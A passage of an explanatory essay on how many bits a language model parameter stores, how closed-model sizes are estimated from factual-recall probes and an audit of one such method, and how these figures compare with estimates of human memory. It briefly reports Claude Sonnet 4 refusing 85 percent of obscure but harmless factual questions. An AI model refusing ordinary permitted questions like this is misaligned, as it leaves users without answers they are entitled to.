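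Later experiments with random data also gave lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100-bit random strings and found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Their models were still improving slowly when training ended, so may not have reached their limit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. In both studies, as in the earlier ones, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Bits per parameter seem to depend much more on the task and the training method than on the model's size.

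In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity is proportional to size. They trained models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showed them each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that could learn them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each extra unit of width multiplied the number of facts a model could learn.

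However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for every word or name in the model's vocabulary. In these experiments each new person or place got its own row, so the table grew with the data. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it. Counting them all gives 2.2 bits per parameter, and the six largest sets gave between 2.04 and 2.19. Basareh and colleagues therefore got almost the same figure as Allen-Zhu and Li, with up to 40 times as many exposures.

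Basareh and colleagues have a stronger case against a 2024 estimate by Xingyu Lu and colleagues, who calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They point out that Lu's calculation relied on 50 to 200 passes through the data, even though the same study found that recall kept improving up to about 1,000. A model trained for more passes might need fewer parameters.

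### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Developers often store parameters in fewer bits than they used during training, which is called quantization. An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values, and a 4-bit parameter only 16. Allen-Zhu and Li found that converting a trained model from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce its capacity, but converting it to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. They suggested that a model might keep more capacity if it trained with 4-bit parameters from the start.

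*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this with the same kind of biographies. The table gives its results for models with about 27 million parameters.

| How the model used its parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit training and storage | 1.72 |
| 8-bit training | 1.59–1.68 |
| 4-bit training | 1.00–1.23 |
| 16-bit training, then conversion to 4 bits | 0.12–0.17 |

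The model kept most of its capacity when it was trained in 4 bits, but lost nearly all of it when it was converted to 4 bits after training. The higher figure for 4-bit training came from a schedule that kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, high until the last tenth of training. In a single run with a larger, 47-million-parameter model, 4-bit training under the standard schedule kept only about a third of the 16-bit capacity. It is unclear whether that decline would continue at larger sizes, because with even fewer bits per parameter, the researchers traced similar losses to a training instability that they could largely prevent.

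A real language model also lost a lot of memorised text. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that converting a model with 410 million parameters to 4 bits removed nearly three-quarters of the passages it could repeat word for word, but a little under half of its general ability to predict text. Converting it to 8 bits removed almost nothing.

Training at low precision can also make a model learn facts more slowly. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), models trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. Their overall loss was at most about 2 percent worse, so a developer who looked only at the loss would hardly notice the difference.

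### From small models to large ones

Kimi K3 has 5,600 times as many parameters as the largest models in the biography experiments, and nobody has run a test of this kind near that size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) comes closer to practical models. It measures adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter. These results agree well with the earlier figures, but they do not measure how much the Qwen models themselves had stored.

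Evidence from ordinary training is less encouraging. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) finds diminishing returns from both larger models and more data among models with more than a billion parameters. It also finds signs of an upper bound on how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining. Real text repeats facts unevenly, so a model may see some facts too few times to store them even when it has spare capacity.

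Larger models need fewer exposures to memorise data. Nguyen and colleagues found that this is true even of random strings, because a model that has memorised many strings memorises new ones faster. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some strings after seeing them once.

None of these experiments measured skills. A birthday contains a known number of bits, but nobody knows how many bits it takes to write a program or find a proof. The rule for long multiplication fits in a paragraph, yet a network may need many parameters to carry it out reliably. A model could have enough parameters to store many facts but too few for some kind of reasoning, and researchers would not discover this by measuring bits per parameter.

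### The capacity of Kimi K3

At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters could hold 5.6e12 bits, or 700 gigabytes. The real figure is probably lower because the model stores its parameters at 4 bits each. At that precision it can hold at most about 1.4 terabytes, and reaching 3.6 bits per parameter would take 90% of that maximum.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Capacity of Kimi K3 |
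|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit or 32-bit parameters | 3.6 | 1,260 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 700 GB |
| The same, in a mixture of experts | 1.5 | 540 GB |
| 4-bit training throughout | 1.0–1.2 | 350–430 GB |
| 4-bit conversion after training, Allen-Zhu and Li | 0.7 | 245 GB |
| 4-bit conversion after training, Paudel and Sheshappanavar | 0.14 | 49 GB |

None of the 4-bit experiments matches Kimi K3 exactly. According to NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, Kimi K3's training took 4-bit storage into account only from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers. By then it had learned most of its facts. Training with 4-bit storage in mind let the model adapt to the coarser numbers, which a simple conversion does not, so the lowest figures in the table are probably too low for Kimi K3. If the losses from 4-bit training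 and from the mixture of experts both apply in full, and multiply, Kimi K3 can hold roughly 310 to 390 gigabytes. The mixture-of-experts loss could be larger than in the experiment, because Kimi K3 uses only 3.7 percent of its parameters for each token.

Training also probably did not fill all of that space with facts. The sample biography is about 70 tokens long, so 5.6e12 bits of such facts would take about 118 billion biographies. Showing each one 1,000 times would require about 8e15 tokens, more than 500 times as many as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Even at 1 bit per parameter and 100 exposures, the training set would have to be 27 times as large as Kimi K2's. Kimi K3 may need fewer repetitions than the small models did, and it also memorises things other than facts, but it probably stores much less knowledge than its parameters could hold.

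## Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

If a parameter can hold only a few bits, a model needs more parameters to store more facts. This applies only to facts that cannot be deduced from others, such as the year a small town was founded.

This suggests a way to estimate the size of closed models, since anyone can ask them questions. A minimum based on counting facts would be far too low, however, because nobody can ask a model about everything and models probably store much less than their parameters could hold. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, used a less direct method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, posted in April 2026. Li put the same questions to many open models, measured how the score rises with size, and used that relationship to convert a closed model's score into a parameter count.

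### The questions and the fitted line

Li collected 1,400 questions and used six reference models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of obscurity, 200 to a tier. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Example | Reference model (parameters) |
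|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0.5 billion) |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | Qwen 2.5 7B (7.6 billion) |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3 32B (32 billion) |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3 235B (235 billion) |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) |
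| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | None |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82 percent of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty Li requested. Because a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know, most of the harder questions came from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists. To answer a question about a scientist, a model must name the person's research field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author.

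In the April version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Naming a scientist's field without any supporting detail earned half a point. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. Li averaged the points within each tier and then averaged the seven results.

Li fitted a straight line relating the scores of 89 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, to the logarithm of their size. The line accounted for 91.7 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). Part of this pattern follows from how Li chose the questions. A model that correctly answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it would score 1/7 at 0.5 billion parameters and 5/7 at a trillion, a rise of 0.17 for each tenfold increase in size, compared with 0.147 for Li's line. The better evidence for the method is that the other 84 models, from many developers,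 also fall fairly close to the line.

Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51. This fits the laboratory finding that nearly all of a model's experts can store facts. The true difference may be smaller, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters, and such a narrow range tends to lower R².

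### From a score to a size

The line Li fitted in April was:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log10(parameters in billions)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10 to the power 3.99 is about 9,800. The model's estimated size is thus about 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.8 trillion. Li's unrounded figures give 9.7 trillion.

Small errors in a model's score produce large errors in its estimated size. A score 0.01 higher raises the estimate by 17 percent, and one 0.07 higher triples it. Li's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 was therefore wide, from 3.2 trillion to about 29 trillion parameters. Even that interval depends on how well the line fits open models, very few of which have more than a trillion parameters. Estimates above 1.6 trillion, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, are extrapolations.

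### The audit

Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code and published an audit on the forum LessWrong. They found that the code differed from the paper in a way that greatly changed the results. Li wrote that a tier's score could fall below zero if a model gave enough wrong answers, but the code replaced every negative tier score with zero.

The floor at zero mattered most for small models, which tend to guess when they do not know the answer. Models under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and about −0.39 without it. Models above 500 billion parameters fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore made the line almost twice as steep, at about 0.28 for each tenfold increase in size.

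A steeper line gives smaller size estimates for the strongest models. On Li's original line, a model with a trillion parameters scores 0.573, and the score rises by 0.147 with each tenfold increase in size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.146 above 0.573, which makes it about ten times as large as a trillion-parameter model. If the score rose by 0.28 per tenfold increase, the same difference would make it only about three times as large.

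The auditors also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about scientists used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. Li gave Greenland as the location of Cape Simpson, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Li listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases, so a well-informed model could lose a point for giving databases, the better answer.

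With both corrections, the estimates fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Benjamin and Lawrence thought the drop revealed problems with the method, because a defensible change in scoring could alter the estimates so much. They did not present the lower figures as the models' true sizes.

The corrected method was not clearly more accurate than Li's original. Without the floor, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90 percent interval widened from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. Results for models of known size were mixed. For Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, Li's original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected method estimated 0.68 trillion. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, but the corrected method estimated 564 billion for V3 and 760 billion for R1.

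### Li's reply and revision

In a reply to the auditors, Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the combination of penalty, floor and reference models.

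By July, Li had revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The new version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so no tier's score can fall below zero and the floor at zero has no effect. It drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models. The new line starts at a score of 0.242 for a model with 1 billion parameters and rises by 0.159 for each tenfold increase in size. GPT-5.5 now scores 0.826, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

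| Model | April paper | Audit | July revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

To test the revised line, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. But it was about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, seven times the real size, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Musk's figures for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 both fall within Li's revised intervals, but each interval spans a factor of ten.

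Removing the penalty also creates a new problem, because a refusal now scores no better than a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 percentage points lower, enough to make its estimated size about 22 times smaller. Li thinks most of this gap probably reflects caution rather than missing knowledge, so estimates for models that often refuse are best read as minimums.

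The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the order of two models. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, appears to be four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7. With a two-point penalty, Opus appears slightly larger. Both scoring methods fit open models about equally well, so that fit doesn't show which method is right for closed models.

The instructions in Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the project's code repository, include a sample run that estimates GPT-4.1 at 400 billion parameters, but the revised paper gives 2.2 trillion. The sample may be left over from an earlier version. The repository also has notes on how easily a company could manipulate the estimate for its own model.

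### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić tested how well models remember texts that nearly all of them were trained on many times. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the United States Constitution. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words from random places in each text and asked for the next word. Larger models get more of these words right.

For 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, Nikolić combined the results into a single index, z, and fitted a curve:

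parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.617z)

Each extra point on the index multiplies the estimated size by about 1.85. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić halves the curve's estimate to get a cautious lower bound. A separate test compares the model being sized directly with each of the dense models. If its recall of the texts is reliably better than that of a 405-billion-parameter model, it probably has at least 405 billion parameters. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

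Nikolić then tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The lower bounds ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the models' true sizes. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash had a bound of 405 billion, GPT-5.3 217 billion and GPT-5.4 111 billion.

If the bound for Opus 4.6 is also between 11 and 86 percent of the model's true size, the model has between 0.5 trillion and 3.9 trillion parameters. This is a rough guess, because Nikolić found no fixed ratio between the bounds and the true sizes. The method cannot set a firm upper limit, because a model that had memorized all 37 texts would get a perfect score regardless of its size.

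The two methods sometimes disagree about which of two models is larger. By Li's April estimates, Claude Haiku 4.5 was less than half the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikolić's bound was higher for Haiku 4.5, at 49 billion parameters, than for 3.5 Haiku, at 35 billion. Nikolić attributes Li's result to the newer model's refusals, which are less of a problem when the task is to continue a famous book.

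### How far the estimates are from brain scale

These disagreements affect the ranking of companies more than the comparison with the brain. The top of Li's original interval for GPT-5.5, about 29 trillion parameters, is a tenth of the 2020 estimate of 300 trillion, and the top of the revised interval is a twentieth of it.

One estimate in the April paper came closer, at 41 trillion parameters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its interval reached 122 trillion, just above the low end of brain scale. But Li had chosen the sixth-tier questions partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference model for that tier, could answer them, so the revision leaves the model out of the estimates.

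A well-trained model of brain scale should also be easy to spot. Li's revised line reaches a perfect score at a little under 60 trillion parameters, so a model with 300 trillion should answer nearly every question, including those in the seventh tier. The best current models get only 22 to 28 percent of that tier right, and some of those answers are probably lucky guesses. The test could miss a huge model trained on too little text, as Alibaba's M6 was, because the test detects only parameters that store facts learned in training.

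### Skills improved and recall did not

One finding from the April paper held up in every check the auditors made. Li compared 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026 and found that newer models did not score higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. The score changed by −0.001 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If recall had followed the densing law, the score would have risen by 0.0117 a month, or about 0.36 over the whole period. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis allowing for differences between developers and model families, excluding the reference models, and with and without the floor. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. They noted that this does not refute the densing law in general, because the law concerns tests of skill and common knowledge, not recall of obscure facts.

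The July revision, with 100 models, gives a rise of 0.0013 a month, again indistinguishable from zero. The top of its margin of error is 0.0033 a month. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to reach the same score would fall by a factor of 1.8 each year, so the data do not rule out some improvement. Under the densing law, the yearly factor would be about 11.

Li also compared these results with scores that developers had published on other tests. The table gives the monthly change in score for models of the same size, and R², which measures how well size alone predicts the score.

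| Test | Content | Change per month (percentage points) | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Mostly obscure facts | +0.09 | 0.91 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | +0.03 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | +0.58 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | +0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | +1.99 | 0.52 |

On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size improved by about 24 points in a year, while they hardly improved on the two tests of plain recall. This is a large difference, although the SimpleQA figures come from only ten models and some of the rise on the exam-style tests may come from training on similar questions.

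Li attributes the flat trend to the fact that better methods can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. That is true of a model with no spare capacity, but today's models probably have some, so the trend may partly reflect what developers choose to train on. For well-known places and institutions, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge leave out the year it opened. A developer could raise such scores by repeating obscure facts more often in training, but would have little reason to if the model can look them up.

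Skill per parameter has risen quickly since 2023, while facts per parameter have stayed about the same. Parameter count is now a good guide to how many facts a model stores, but a much poorer guide to how well it reasons. If a transformative model mainly needs skill, better training can keep reducing the size it requires, but the progress of the past three years has done little to shrink a model that must store a very large number of specific facts in its own parameters.

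## How much a mind needs to store

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters could hold 6e14 bits, or 75 terabytes. Experiments on human memory suggest that people retain far less than that in a lifetime, perhaps less than a gigabyte. If a mind has so little to store, a model of it might need far fewer than 3e14 parameters. This argument works only if storage determines how large a network has to be.

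### What synapses could hold

Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches of the receiving neuron. Larger spines generally have stronger synapses, so researchers can use spine size to estimate strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used spine sizes to estimate how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. They looked for places where one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of a neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in the size of their spines would reflect imprecision in how the brain adjusts them.

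They found 17 such pairs in electron microscope images from three rats. The images showed the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The two spines in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.083. Across the whole sample, the largest spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest. For an observer to tell two neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before. The number of sizes that fit into the range is then:

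ln(60) ÷ ln(1.17) ≈ 26

Picking out one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

The same group later found that a single unusual spine could change this method's result a great deal, because the method assumed that spines could take any size between the smallest and the largest. Adding one very large spine from an older study would have raised the count to 39. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) instead sorted 288 spines from one of the rats into size classes and counted only the classes that contained spines. They found 24, or 25 with the very large spine. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse could store 4.59 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

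Other measurements vary more. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several sets of mammalian data, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) reports that capacity also differs between parts of the hippocampus and changes when synapses strengthen.

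1e14 synapses could hold about 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits each, or 24 terabytes at 1.9 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could hold at most about 0.7 terabytes, while a model with 3e14 parameters could hold 75 terabytes, which is close to the higher figure for the brain. These measurements therefore give no reason to think that brain-scale counts are too high.

However, the figures for synapses and parameters measure different things. The 4.7 bits come from counting the states a synapse can be in, while the 2 bits per parameter measure the facts a model can recall. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values but holds only about 2 bits of facts. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction for the brain. An observer who could inspect every synapse could read all the bits, but the brain has to retrieve them through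 the firing of its neurons.

A 4-bit parameter is a closer comparison, because it has 16 possible values and a synapse has 24. Small models trained at that precision stored 1.0 to 1.2 bits per parameter. Nobody has measured how many bits each synapse in a brain stores in practice, but if it were the same, 1e14 synapses would hold about 14 terabytes, still 20 times the most that Kimi K3 could hold.

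The brain may also store information in ways that these estimates leave out, such as in which neurons are connected. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 cells, its location alone would record about 10 bits. There is also some doubt about whether synapses store lasting memories at all. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists evidence that they don't. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook's proposal that neurons store memories through the activity of their genes is speculative.

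### What people appear to retain

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, tried to measure how much people remember without assumptions about synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and were tested minutes or days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory could raise the score. People who had not been exposed to the material often took the same test, which showed how many answers were guesses.

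Suppose people who have studied a text get 75 percent of true-or-false questions right, and people who have not get 50 percent. By the standard formula, those who studied have retained about 0.19 bits per question. Landauer divided the total retained by the time spent studying and got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than 1e9 bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold 1e9 bits in half a billion parameters.

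The main objection is that these experiments tested only what people could recall or recognise from a study session. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person stores when learning to ride a bicycle. Landauer seems to have accepted a limit of this kind, since the title of his 1988 reply to a critic calls the figure an estimate of how much people remember, "not of underlying cognitive capacities".

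*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much information an English speaker has to learn about the language. The estimate compares a learner's uncertainty about each part of the language before and after learning it.

| Part of the language | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sound patterns of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
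| Meanings of those words and idioms | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |
| Total | about 12.5 million |

Word meanings make up most of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions and estimated that locating the region takes about 1 bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. For grammar, they used 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions. There are two ways to group the words in a three-word sentence, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. Longer sentences have many more possible groupings, so they take more bits. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates of the total range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, depending on the assumptions.

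"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language. The estimate leaves out several things speakers know, including which words tend to follow one another, how tone of voice changes meaning, and what people imply without saying it. Language models are trained to predict the next word, so leaving out word sequences is a large omission for a comparison with them. At 2 bits per parameter, 12.5 million bits would fit in about 6 million parameters, but nobody has built a model that small with an adult's command of English.

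In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used human behaviour to estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. A fast typist produces 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. A record-holding solver of Rubik's cubes looked at a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second.

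A person who learned at 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would acquire about 3e10 bits. Zheng and Meister add at most 6e9 bits for the genome, for a total of 3.6e10 bits, or a little under 5 gigabytes. That would fit in 18 billion parameters. Some of their sources give higher rates, up to 45 bits per second for reading and 50 for recognising objects. At 50 bits per second, a century of learning would come to about 20 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of what 3e14 parameters could hold.

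The low rate depends on what is counted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover when they trip. Sauerbrei said including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, but found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

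Zheng and Meister considered whether people might learn much more without being aware of it. Their main example is an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Kittens normally see lines across 180 degrees, but these saw a range of only about 40. Learning that restriction amounts to log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits, which shows that a large change in wiring can reflect very little information. But the example involves only one simple statistic, and learning to recognise thousands of objects or to keep one's balance could require far more information.

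### How much there is in the training text

A model can store more than one person knows. Developers have trained large models on about 15 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone could read. If a token averages four characters and each character carries 1 bit, the whole text contains 6e13 bits, or 7.5 terabytes. A model with 3e14 parameters could hold ten times that much. Even uncompressed, at 8 bits per character, the text would take up 4.8e14 bits and still fit.

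The facts in the text would take up less space than its exact wording. If the text were as dense in facts as Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial biographies, which contain 47.6 bits in about 70 tokens, 15 trillion tokens would contain 10 trillion bits of facts, enough to fill 5 trillion parameters. The true figure is probably much lower, because ordinary text repeats the same facts many times.

| What a model would store | Bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
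|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25e7 | 6 million |
| A lifetime of memories, by Landauer's estimate | 1e9 | 500 million |
| A century at 10 bits per second, plus the genome | 3.6e10 | 18 billion |
| Facts in 15 trillion tokens, if none repeated | 1e13 | 5 trillion |
| The exact text of 15 trillion tokens | 6e13 | 30 trillion |
| The states of 1e14 synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 4.7e14 | 235 trillion |

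Kimi K3 could store about a tenth of the training text word for word. This may not be a disadvantage, because Morris and colleagues found that small models began to learn general patterns once their training data no longer fitted in their parameters. A brain-scale model could store all of today's training text, so it might memorise more of it without becoming better at anything else, but nobody has trained such a model well enough to find out.

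A model could also learn from sources other than text, such as video. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries up to 1e8 bits per second from each eye. At that rate, the signals from one eye would fill 3e14 parameters in about 70 days. Most of this information is repetitive, and people remember very little of it, but a model that learned from years of video would not run out of material to store.

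### Whether storage determines size

The argument that storage capacity makes brain-scale estimates too high has three premises:

1. A parameter can hold about 2 bits.
2. A capable mind has to store far less than 6e14 bits.
3. A network with enough room for what it has to store is also large enough for everything else it has to do.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from small models, but the argument could hold even if that figure is far off. At 0.14 bits per parameter, the lowest figure from the experiments with 4-bit parameters, storing Landauer's 1e9 bits would take only about 7 billion parameters.

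How much a mind has to store is less certain. If people needed 6e14 bits, memory experiments like Landauer's would have measured only one part in 600,000 of what a brain holds. Filling that much space in 30 years of 16-hour days would require storing about a million bits per second. The eyes take in more than that, so it is not impossible, but no experiment has found people retaining information at anything like this rate. The second premise is therefore probably true of facts and events, but it is less certain for skills, because nobody has a good way to count the bits in them.

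The claim that enough storage makes a network large enough is the weakest part of the argument. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest reference model in Li's study of factual knowledge, has about half a billion parameters, the number needed for Landauer's estimate, but it reasons far worse than an educated adult. This does not prove that half a billion parameters are too few, because better training would improve a model of that size, and Qwen's developers trained it on fragments of web text instead of one person's memories. But it does show that a model can have room for a lifetime of memories without having an adult's abilities.

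Kimi K3 could store about 150 times as much as Zheng and Meister estimate a person learns in a lifetime, yet it still fails at some tasks that people can do. Lack of storage evidently doesn't explain most of these failures, though a shortage of parameters for some kinds of processing might.

A network also needs parameters to process information, and the size of its output is a poor guide to how many. In Zheng and Meister's example, the image-recognition network AlexNet uses 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 labels, or 10 bits. The brain likewise devotes many neurons to perception and movement. Zheng and Meister think the large volume of signals from the senses plausibly explains why those parts of the brain are so large, but they have no such explanation for the parts that make decisions.

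They suggest that the brain's spare capacity leaves room for inefficient ways of storing memories. If the brain does store memories inefficiently, a model could manage with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. But they found little evidence that the brain keeps duplicate neurons as a backup. In the retina, for example, only one neuron of each type covers each point in the field of view. The extra synapses may therefore have a use that memory tests do not detect.

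Even so, a model may not need a parameter for every synapse the brain uses for perception. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, which analyse different small patches of the view in much the same way. An image-recognition network can apply one set of parameters to every patch. If the brain's modules were exact copies, a model could replace all 10,000 with the parameters of one. This repetition is a better reason than storage to suspect that synapse counts overstate the parameters needed for vision, but nobody knows how repetitive the rest of the brain is. A model that does expert work entirely in text also doesn't need the synapses that control balance and posture.

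Cotra derived the 2020 estimate of 3e14 parameters from the amount of computation a brain performs, so showing that a mind has less than 6e14 bits to remember does not affect that reasoning. The storage figures do rule out one possible defence of the estimate, that a model would need that many parameters just to store what an expert knows. They do not rule out that a network needs far more parameters to learn something than to remember it afterwards, for instance because a larger network can learn from fewer examples.

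## The case that brain-scale size buys learning from less data

By age 30, a person has lived for about 1e9 seconds. With 1e14 synapses, the low estimate for a human brain, that is about 1e5 synapses per second of experience. Language models instead have more data than parameters. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 on about 15 tokens per parameter. This difference supports the strongest reply to the claim that brain-scale counts are too high, which is that a brain may need so many connections because it has so little to learn from, while a model can manage with few parameters because it reads far more than any person could.

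The contrast is even greater for language alone. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates that a college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is roughly 460 million tokens, which gives the brain about 220,000 synapses per token. Kimi K2 trained on 34,000 times as many tokens.

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that all this input might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even at 100 billion tokens, a brain would have 1,000 synapses per token. Patel doubts that the extra input explains much, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

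Extra connections might let a large network learn more from the same experience than a small one, if the training method favours solutions that also work on new cases. A network with more parameters than examples can fit those examples in many ways. It can memorise them and then do badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting, but some solutions work on new examples too.

### Hinton's argument

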